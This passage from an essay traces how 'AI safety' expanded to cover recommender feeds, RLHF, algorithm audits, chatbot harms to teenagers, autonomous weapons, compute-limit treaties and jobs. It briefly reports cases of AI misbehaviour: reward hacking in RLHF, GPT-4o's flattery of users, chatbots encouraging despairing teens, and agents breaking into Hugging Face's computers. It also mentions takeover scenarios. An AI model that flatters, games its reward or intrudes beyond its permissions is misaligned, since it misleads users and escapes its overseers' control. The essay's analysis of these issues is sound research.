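A later experiment on real people supports part of his argument. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks. Moving people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms had found no political effects. The X result is good evidence that a feed can change opinions, but it does not show that the algorithm had learned to make users more predictable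 because predictable users click more.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher then at the Partnership on AI, was more interested in how to fix these systems. In *What are you optimizing for?* (2021), Stray, Vendrov and colleagues treated designing a recommendation algorithm as an alignment problem, and called clickbait one of its earliest recognised failures. Companies had rewarded clicks and got misleading headlines, so they tried measures that were harder to game, such as how long a reader stayed on a page. Later they trained classifiers on examples of clickbait that people had labelled.

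The 2021 paper describes companies using much the same process for hateful posts, misinformation and users' wellbeing. Someone notices a problem, staff or contractors label examples, a classifier learns from the labels, and engineers adjust the ranking. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Facebook changed several of its systems to favour "meaningful social interactions", which it used as a proxy for wellbeing, though it had published no results on whether users felt better. Problems that trust and safety teams had treated as rule enforcement thus became questions about what an algorithm should optimise for.

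Stray and colleagues thought this approach too slow and too dependent on what designers happened to notice. It could also create new problems, since rewarding time spent in an app might reduce clickbait but increase addiction. They suggested giving users a say in the design and asking them to rate how well a month of recommendations had served their goals. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) continued this work with specialists from fields including journalism, law, psychology and AI alignment.

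Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) have since tested alternative rankings on users. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, they used a browser extension to reorder the posts that 9,386 people saw on three platforms over six months, during the 2024 American presidential election. Participants received either their normal feeds or one of five alternative rankings. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that the alternatives reduced polarisation without reducing engagement. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the results may not apply to people who use the platforms on their phones.

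### How an algorithm audit works

Most researchers cannot inspect a platform's code or data, so they test its algorithm from outside. They create accounts, give each one an age and an interest, and have a program use them roughly as a person would and log every recommendation. The researchers then compare accounts that differ in only one respect. If the feeds differ by more than chance would explain, the difference between the accounts is the likely cause.

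Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, used this method to check how TikTok treats minors under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms. The DSA bars platforms from showing minors advertisements based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict someone's interests. But its definition of an advertisement covers only content that the platform is paid to promote, so it excludes a video that a cosmetics brand pays an influencer to make.

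The researchers set up four pairs of accounts in December 2025, with internet connections in Germany. Each pair had one user aged 16 or 17 and one aged 20 or 21, of the same gender and with the same interest in beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. A program spent a day signalling each account's interest to TikTok by searching for relevant videos, watching them to the end, liking them and saving them. It then used TikTok's main feed for an hour a day over ten days, running both accounts in a pair at the same time. The program used a language model to identify videos that matched the account's interest and skipped the rest.

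A second AI model then used three frames from each video to sort it into one of four groups: formal advertisements, commercial videos that the creator had labelled, unlabelled commercial videos, and everything else. Two of the researchers checked samples by hand. They dropped the politics pair, partly because its feeds had filled with AI-generated satire and videos about Pakistani politics that the model classified badly. On 113 videos from the other pairs, the model's sorting matched their judgments about 90% of the time.

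Some advertisements will match a user's interests by coincidence, so the researchers calculated the share of an account's advertisements that matched its interest, then subtracted the share on that topic among accounts of the same age with other interests. If 60% of a young gamer's advertisements were for games, compared with 10% for minors with other interests, the profiling effect would be 50 percentage points.

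The six remaining accounts saw 7,095 videos, of which 1,346 were commercial.

| Interest | Commercial share of the minor's feed | Commercial share of the adult's feed |
|---|---|---|
| Beauty | 26.0% (169 of 651) | 22.6% (246 of 1,088) |
| Fitness | 5.1% (45 of 876) | 22.8% (534 of 2,341) |
| Gaming | 5.9% (51 of 868) | 23.7% (301 of 1,271) |

Solarova and colleagues found no evidence of profiling in the formal advertisements that minors saw, so TikTok was obeying the rule on this test. But the other commercial videos minors saw closely matched their interests. Profiling in these videos was five to eight times as strong as in formal advertisements shown to adults, and strongest in the videos that creators had failed to label.

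Because the audit had only three pairs, it is better evidence that this can happen than of how often it does. The statistical test also treated each advertisement as a separate observation, although hundreds of them came from the same few accounts. And the accounts had trained TikTok's algorithm to show them beauty or gaming videos, so it may have matched commercial videos to their interests only because it matches all videos that way. Solarova and colleagues don't accept this as an excuse, since the child still receives targeted marketing. They want the EU to widen its definition of advertising.

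The DSA also requires the largest platforms to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they comply with the law, including the duty to assess risks to minors, public debate and users' wellbeing. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) examined the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which appeared in late 2024. The auditors had followed a standard that draws on financial auditing and has them read documents, interview managers and watch procedures. These methods can work for a company's accounts, which stay fairly stable, but a recommendation algorithm behaves differently for each user.

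A company's documents may also be wrong about what its system does. *Beyond the Checkbox* cites research which found that TikTok attached the explanation "You commented on similar videos" to 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read the explanation could not have noticed the error. Solarova and colleagues therefore propose adding tests with simulated users to the official audits.

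Audits can also test part of Russell's argument, that algorithms push people towards extremes. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts through American internet connections and collected more than 80,000 videos. On climate change and vaccines, TikTok tended to steer accounts towards neutral material. It strongly promoted videos about American politics and drifted towards left-leaning ones, whereas several earlier studies had found a drift to the right. The direction seems to depend on the topic and the time. Because test accounts have no opinions to change, an audit can show what an algorithm recommends but not how it affects people.

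### Training on human feedback

Companies use clicks to train recommendation algorithms. For chatbots they also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which came from researchers concerned with alignment. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, wanted to teach machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do backflips from about 900 answers.

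For a chatbot, the procedure has three steps:

1. The chatbot writes two or more answers to the same request. A rater follows written guidelines and picks the better one.
2. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, r, and estimates the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B as 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices as closely as possible.
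3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the chatbot strays far from its original behaviour. Without it, the chatbot may find strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking.

A rater may prefer an answer because it follows the user's instructions, because it is true, or because it declines to write a racist joke, and the reward model learns from all of these choices in the same way. The guidelines AI companies wrote for raters therefore became a kind of content policy. Unlike the rules that trust and safety teams used to remove users' posts, these guidelines shaped what a model would write in the first place.

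The two aims came together within a few months. In early 2022 OpenAI used this method to make InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that followed instructions. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times larger. But OpenAI had told raters to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, and it acknowledged that the model would usually follow an instruction even if the result could do harm. That April, researchers at Anthropic described training a chatbot to be both "helpful" and "harmless". In some conversations their raters chose the more helpful reply. In others they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one, so that training could steer the chatbot away from it.

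Anthropic's researchers found that being helpful and avoiding harm could conflict, because a chatbot can avoid all harm by refusing to answer. Since then, developers have had to decide how much offence or danger justifies a refusal. Trust and safety teams are familiar with this question, but the staff who answer it now often work in alignment.

Training AI on human feedback can cause a problem similar to the one Russell saw in optimizing for clicks. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The model had learned to agree because users rewarded agreement. OpenAI said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

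Developers often call the filters that screen users' requests and a chatbot's answers "content safety". François and colleagues note that its categories are similar, but not identical, to those of trust and safety. Trust and safety mainly protects users from one another, whereas AI developers also have to protect users from the system and the system from malicious users.

### Lists of harms

Once a company trains a model to avoid harm, it needs a list of harms. Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind published an influential one in December 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT, and a revised version in 2022. It contains 21 risks in six areas:

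- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion;
- information hazards, such as revealing private data;
- misinformation;
- malicious uses, such as fraud and cyberattack;
- harms from human-computer interaction, such as relying too much on a system because it seems human;
- environmental and socioeconomic harms, including effects on jobs.

The list combined subjects from AI ethics, trust and safety, and the study of misuse. Its six areas did not include loss of control. The 2022 version separated observed risks from anticipated ones and put overreliance on humanlike systems in the second group.

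Between 2021 and 2023, "safety" was becoming the usual word for a range of harms that had itself changed little. Weidinger and colleagues presented their 2021 report, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, as a contribution to "responsible innovation". In 2023 Weidinger led another paper on a similar range of harms, titled *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. By then OpenAI had also put bias and hate speech under "safety challenges" in its GPT-4 system card.

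### Google's images and its reorganisation

In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew America's founding fathers as Black, and Nazi-era German soldiers as people of several races. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people. The company said it had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because users around the world might want that when they asked for a picture of, say, a football player, but it had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests.

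Image generators learn from pictures on the internet, and without adjustment they tend to show doctors as men and beautiful women as white. Researchers in AI ethics had complained about such stereotypes for years. Google tried to correct for them in Gemini, but its adjustment produced false pictures of history. Albergotti treated the episode as a dispute about AI safety, and wrote that people now counted the choice of which ethnicities an image generator should include as part of the subject. The episode also strengthened complaints about "woke AI".

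Google's own organisation had been moving the same way. Its Responsible Innovation team had reviewed products against the company's ethical principles for AI, and a spokesman told Wired that Google had moved 90% of the team into Trust and Safety. Wired reported the move a few weeks before the Gemini pictures became news, so it was not a response to them. Many of the people who had handled AI ethics at Google now belonged to a department with "safety" in its name. The move alone does not show that their work changed, and Google may have had administrative reasons for it.

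### Chatbots and teenagers

Users' wellbeing became a much larger part of AI safety after several families blamed chatbots for their children's deaths. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide that February, and she said he had become emotionally dependent on one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the case to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

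The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI in August 2025, four months after his suicide. They alleged that OpenAI's monitoring had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but that the company had never ended a conversation. OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. On the day of the lawsuit, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

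The lawsuits cannot establish how often chatbots cause or prevent such deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its users in a given week, then more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among so many people in distress, some would die whether or not they used a chatbot. Each case raises the narrower question of what the chatbot wrote and whether different training would have led to a better reply.

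These cases fit awkwardly into the older categories of misuse and loss of control, because the teenagers were not using the chatbots to hurt other people and the chatbots were not escaping human control. The failure is closer to the one Stray and colleagues described in recommendation algorithms, where satisfying an immediate preference can work against what a person would endorse on reflection. A chatbot that encourages a despairing user may be doing what the user wants at that moment.

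The cases fit more easily under the definition from safety engineering. Engineers have always counted deaths as harm, so including these cases is not vertical creep. But the harm comes about in a new way, through months of conversation. Fearnley and Habli suggest that AI systems that adapt their outputs to each person can worsen emotional vulnerabilities in a way older machines could not.

American states have begun to regulate companion chatbots, which simulate a friendship or other personal relationship. New York's law took effect in November 2025. It requires companies to look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services, and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. California's law, which took effect in January 2026, requires companies to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users. When companies know that a user is a minor, they must also suggest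 a break at least every three hours and take measures against sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters.

Sexual images came under AI law in a different way. Trust and safety teams had long removed intimate pictures posted without the subject's consent. Around the start of 2026, X users got its chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children, so one company both made and hosted the pictures. In July the EU amended the AI Act, its general law on AI systems. The National Law Review reported that month, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that the changes ban AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026.

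## How job losses and arms control came in

Arms races and falls in the demand for human labour result from what many governments and employers do at once, often with systems that work as intended. A company can do little about either on its own, though it can retrain a chatbot that encourages a despairing teenager. The 2015 research priorities included both subjects. Since then, arms control has become part of AI safety largely through campaigns and treaty proposals, and jobs largely through official reports and an argument that links work to human control.

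### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. Whoever activates it may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A drone is not an autonomous weapon if a remote operator decides what it hits, when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI.

Arms control efforts on autonomous weapons began outside AI safety. Humanitarian groups, several of which had worked on the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions, launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in 2013. The next year, governments began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers.

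AI researchers joined in large numbers in July 2015, when the Future of Life Institute published *Autonomous Weapons: An Open Letter from AI & Robotics Researchers*. Its signatories argued that if any major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, an arms race was almost inevitable. They warned that because the weapons, unlike nuclear bombs, would need no rare materials, they would become cheap "Kalashnikovs of tomorrow" and eventually reach terrorists and dictators. The signatories called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". The letter did not mention "AI safety", but it came from the same institute as the January letter on robust and beneficial AI, and many of the same people signed both. In 2017 the institute and Stuart Russell released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which swarms of tiny drones hunt people by facial recognition, and showed it to diplomats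 at the Geneva talks.

Some roboticists disagreed. Ronald Arkin of Georgia Tech had argued for years that a machine could follow the laws of war better than a frightened soldier, because it would not need to fire first to protect itself. If he is right, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths. But his argument is about how well a weapon chooses its targets, and the letter was mostly about who would own such weapons and how quickly they would spread. More accurate weapons would not slow an arms race and might speed it up.

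Campaigners also object that nobody may be accountable for an unlawful killing. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, asked governments to spend one year negotiating a binding agreement that would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate others. One of the group's directors spoke of "existential dangers", a phrase the alignment community normally reserves for threats to all of humanity.

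The talks came closer to an agreement in 2026 than they had before. In September an expert group of 128 states agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to news.at's *UN-Konferenz in Genf entscheidet bis Freitag, wie es bei Killerrobotern weitergeht*. The definition had been one of the main points of dispute. The group left it to a November conference, held only every five years, to decide whether the eventual rules would be legally binding.

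The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November with an agreement to continue talks for two more years. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Russian objections over procedure had already forced the cancellation of some formal sessions. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had called in 2023 for a binding treaty by 2026.

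Because the convention works by consensus, a single government can block a new rule. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials therefore want countries to prepare to negotiate elsewhere. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions did this and got treaties in 1997 and 2008, but the United States, Russia and China never joined either one. The countries with the most advanced weapons would probably also stay out of a treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way.

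### A treaty on AI development

A ban on autonomous weapons would restrict one use of AI, but parts of the alignment community want governments to limit how capable AI systems become. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. MIRI, the institute Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, later concluded that only an international agreement could prevent extinction, and its staff published a draft of one in November 2025.

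*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs above 10²². The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. That is roughly twenty times the proposed limit. Existing models could stay in use.

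The draft limits computing because computing is easier to count than intelligence. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

C = n × s × u × t,

where n is the number of chips, s is the operations each can perform per second, u is the fraction of that speed achieved in practice, and t is the time in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If training achieves 40% of that, 1,000 of them would reach the ceiling in about 29 days. Sixteen would need about five years. The draft accordingly requires owners of more than 16 such chips, or the equivalent, to keep them in facilities that inspectors can monitor.

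Inspectors would then have to find out what the registered chips were doing without learning a company's secrets. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), whose title refers to a DeepMind language model. Each chip would occasionally record a short digital fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and saved copies of the model. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read their fingerprints and check that each one matched a point in a declared run. They could also repeat a small part of the training to confirm that the record was genuine. A fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the model, but a developer could not easily fake a record to match it.

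Random checks can catch a large violation without examining every chip. If a secret training run used a fraction f of the registered chips and inspectors checked n registered chips at random, the chance of missing the run would be (1 − f)ⁿ. For a run on 1% of the chips, 300 checks would leave about a 5% chance of missing it. The calculation covers only chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit also wanted governments to track chips from the factory onwards.

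*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker, Kulp and colleagues, describes six partly independent ways of checking compliance, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. They concluded that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI, but that engineers had yet to build or properly test many of the tools. They also warned that governments could abuse such a system to concentrate power.

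### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Advocates of a treaty often compare it with nuclear arms control. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is hard to make, and inspectors can measure how much a country has. Frontier AI needs advanced chips, which are also hard to make. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they are difficult to hide. Enemies can also verify an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did from 1988 by letting each other's inspectors into missile sites.

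In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker concluded that, with enough preparation, the problems of verifying rules on AI could be reduced to a level that nuclear inspectors had managed. The preparation includes an early, incomplete inspection system that governments could tighten quickly if they became alarmed.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker in other ways. Inspectors can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring it, but a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. Anyone who steals a trained model can also run it on ordinary commercial hardware, while a warhead can't be copied. And AI companies and the governments that tax them would lose a great deal of money under a ceiling, whereas nuclear weapons earn their owners nothing.

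Researchers keep finding methods that reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb changes little from year to year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computing needed had halved about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a training run at the legal limit would produce a model that had once required eight times as much computing. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit or stop the research. Scher and colleagues propose doing both, but stopping the research is much harder to police because a few people can work on a better training method without a large data centre.

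The biggest difference may be political. After Hiroshima, no government doubted that nuclear weapons could destroy a city. Governments still disagree about whether superintelligence is possible, let alone whether people would lose control of it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. President Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. "SI", for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI in general.

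### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China, which any such treaty would need, have begun talking about AI, but not about limiting its development. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On 20 September the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, agreed to set up an emergency line for AI incidents. Bessent's examples of shared dangers were runaway agents and non-state attackers, according to now財經's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

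China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue and placed it within the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Axios, 2026).

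That exchange had apparently not taken place by 24 November, when Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round as due that month. The Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that both governments had confirmed it for 27 November, but other outlets did not give the date. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not yet defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

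The incident line is the most concrete part of the plan. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and employ technical staff to handle the reports. He suggested that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, would be a likely reason to use the line. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

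This is closer to the crisis hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 than to a treaty. A hotline doesn't limit weapons, but it makes either side less likely to mistake an accident for an attack. Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that he also expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

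Bessent later went further, telling CNBC that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that the written statements from the summit do not include this agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quotes Xi as saying that AI must always remain "under human control", but the Chinese account mentions no limits on weapons.

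Even if both presidents meant what Bessent described, their understanding would not settle the dispute in Geneva. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Under the looser reading, an officer could comply while launching a thousand autonomous drones with one order. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement that humans would control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement is easier to understand because such decisions are rare and enormous. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the new understanding.

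When the dialogue was first announced in May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested to the news agency AFP that it might cover AI's effects on society, including youth employment. A few years earlier, jobs would have been an odd topic to propose for a meeting about weapons and rogue AI.

### Jobs in official accounts

The British government's discussion paper for the 2023 Bletchley summit listed labour disruption among the risks of advanced AI. The countries at that summit then commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Its first full edition came out in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Both editions sort the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, the last of which come from the wide use of AI across society.

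| | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyberattack; biological and chemical attack | AI-generated content and crime; influence and manipulation; cyberattack; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Unreliability; bias; loss of control | Unreliability; loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

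Labour comes first among the systemic risks in both editions. The second edition concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI's abilities, and labour was the only one of the first edition's six systemic risks to keep its own section. Bias lost its section too. In the most official description of AI safety, jobs have therefore outlasted privacy, copyright and other subjects with longer histories in AI ethics. Neither edition gives autonomous weapons a section, perhaps because the report covers general-purpose AI, while the software that guides a weapon often does only one thing.

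*AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) argues that most AI safety researchers still concentrate on harmful content, manipulation and catastrophes such as engineered diseases, and neglect work, which shapes most people's lives. The paper draws on economics to argue that AI can damage livelihoods over the long run and widen inequality by changing the structure of the labour market. It also compares the largest AI companies to rent-seekers, people who get richer by controlling a resource without producing more of it. These companies train their models on the work of writers and artists, usually without paying them, and then sell products that compete with them.

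The paper proposes support for workers who have to change jobs, international copyright rules, and collective licensing, in which an organisation collects fees from AI companies and distributes them to the people whose work was in the training data. A reader could accept all of these proposals and still think they are a job for labour ministries and copyright lawyers. The paper makes a good case that somebody should do this work, but a weaker one that AI safety researchers have the right skills for it.

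### From jobs to loss of control

Another argument makes employment part of the alignment community's original subject. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues including David Krueger, argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies through a long series of reasonable decisions to let machines do more of the work. Most earlier accounts of loss of control had imagined an AI system that seizes power or deceives its makers, which this argument does not require.

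They first argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws, elections and customers' choices, and partly because institutions have needed people in order to function. A company needs staff, who can quit or strike. A government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and it may fall if the soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd. So even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has some reason to keep it healthy, educated and fairly content.

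AI then becomes a cheaper or better substitute for human work, including managing and making decisions. Competition is enough to drive the change. A company that keeps expensive human staff loses customers to one that doesn't, and a country that slows the process risks falling behind its rivals. As people earn a smaller share of income, companies have less reason to make what ordinary people want to buy.

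Next, the state needs its citizens less. If most tax comes from AI companies, the government can neglect everyone else without losing much revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers are often less accountable to the public because they do not rely on its taxes. Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance would remove the need for willing soldiers and police. Arms control and job losses overlap here because soldiers are also workers, and they can limit what the state does by refusing orders.

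Culture changes in a similar way. Songs, arguments and ideologies have had to spread through human minds, which has somewhat limited how much they could harm the people who held them. If AI systems produce much of culture and also choose what to pass on, that limit weakens.

Finally, people cannot easily use one institution to repair another. Voters might ask the state to restrain the economy, but companies that no longer need workers can spend their wealth on lobbying, and AI-made media can shape what voters want. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence. They count that as an existential catastrophe even if everybody survives, and they think it could later leave people without the means to live.

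The main objection is that people would see this coming and could use AI to stop it. If alignment succeeds, each person's AI system does what that person wants, and few people want to become powerless. An honest AI adviser would warn its user and help organise a response. People could also stop being useful as workers without losing power. Pensioners do not work, yet politicians court them because they vote, and people who own shares would grow richer as machines became more productive.

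Kulveit and colleagues reply that the problem is coordination. An obedient AI system helps its owner compete, and a chief executive whose AI adviser warns of the long-term danger may still have to replace the staff before a competitor does. People have understood climate change for decades without stopping it. A defender of this view can add that pensioners live in countries that still depend on workers, many of whom are their children and expect to be pensioners themselves. No society has yet tested whether votes and property rights survive when the economy and the army need almost nobody. The reply is a convincing reason not to rely on alignment alone, but a less convincing argument that the loss must be permanent, because democracies have sometimes restrained powerful industries and better advice might make that easier.

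### What has happened to jobs so far

The argument depends on AI replacing most human labour, which AI has not come close to doing so far. The clearest signs of any effect are among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen at Stanford used records from ADP, America's largest payroll company, to compare occupations by how many of their tasks AI can do. In the occupations where AI can do the most tasks, such as software development and customer service, employment had fallen among people aged 22 to 25 but had held steady or grown among older workers. The pattern remained when they compared workers within the same company, so a few struggling employers are unlikely to explain it.

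Their August 2026 update, whose title begins "No Widespread Displacement", puts employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This figure is relative, so the gap could widen because employers hire fewer beginners or because other kinds of work grow faster. It does not mean that 19% of these young people lost their jobs. Companies had also hired too many programmers during the pandemic and then faced higher interest rates, although the original study found a similar pattern without technology firms.

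However, Wu reported in September 2026 that unemployment among graduates had not spiked. If AI were shutting young people out of work altogether, one would expect graduate unemployment to be among the first places to show it.

Both findings can be true. Unemployment figures count only people who are looking for work and have none, so they leave out a graduate who wanted to be a programmer but became a teacher or went back to university. If a tenth of young graduates would normally work in the most exposed jobs and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, about 2% of young graduates would have to do something else. If half of them found other work, unemployment among young graduates would rise by about one percentage point, which is hard to tell apart from the effect of an ordinary slowdown. The 2% might still earn less for years, because people learn a profession in entry-level jobs.

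Neither finding is much evidence for or against *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the effects it describes would appear first in broader figures, such as wages' share of national income and the share of tax revenue that comes from wages. A fall in hiring among 22-year-olds is consistent with the first step it describes, but we would also expect one if AI, like earlier technologies, changed which jobs people do without reducing the overall need for workers.

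## The case for counting every harm from AI as a safety matter

Some philosophers and policy researchers think any harm that AI may contribute to is a safety matter, whether it is an engineered virus, a chatbot that fails a suicidal teenager or a shortage of entry-level jobs. These harms have little else in common, but the researchers think there was never a good reason to reserve the word "safety" for only a few of them.

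The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini make the most developed argument for this view in *What Is AI Safety?* (2025). They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or deployment of AI systems. The kind, size and date of the harm make no difference, so a study of biased hiring programs belongs to the field as fully as a study of whether a superintelligent system would seek power. Because the definition includes development, it also covers harm done before anyone uses a system, such as pollution from training it or mistreatment of the workers who prepare its data.

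Even if AI safety covers every harm from AI, some research on the ethics of AI falls outside it. Someone who studies how AI could give citizens new forms of political representation is pursuing a benefit rather than preventing a harm. If an algorithm refuses a person a loan, that person may deserve an explanation even if giving one prevents no future harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also leave out research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and most questions about who may legitimately hold power.

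### What researchers profess and what they act on

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect many AI safety researchers to accept their definition, but argue that these researchers often speak and act as if it were false. They use the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members think they are applying, and its operative concept, which determines how they use a word in practice. For example, a restaurant's staff may believe that "local" on the menu means grown within thirty miles, while the chef uses it for anything grown in the country.

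Harding and Kirk-Giannini find a broad concept of AI safety in many official descriptions of the field. The American AI Safety Institute said it existed to help people understand and reduce the risks of advanced AI, and Wikipedia defined the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences. But Wikipedia also described the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, and Dan Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that safety research should make machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the concept guiding the field in practice is narrower than the one it professes, and that researchers therefore treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal.

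Most of the paper's evidence consists of definitions and mission statements, which record only what people profess. It also cites a study of the AI safety community by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which describes members as interested in preventing catastrophic long-term events. What conferences accept and whom funders pay would be better evidence, but the paper offers little of it. Still, the paper establishes that people profess two different concepts, sometimes within one article.

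### The argument against narrower definitions

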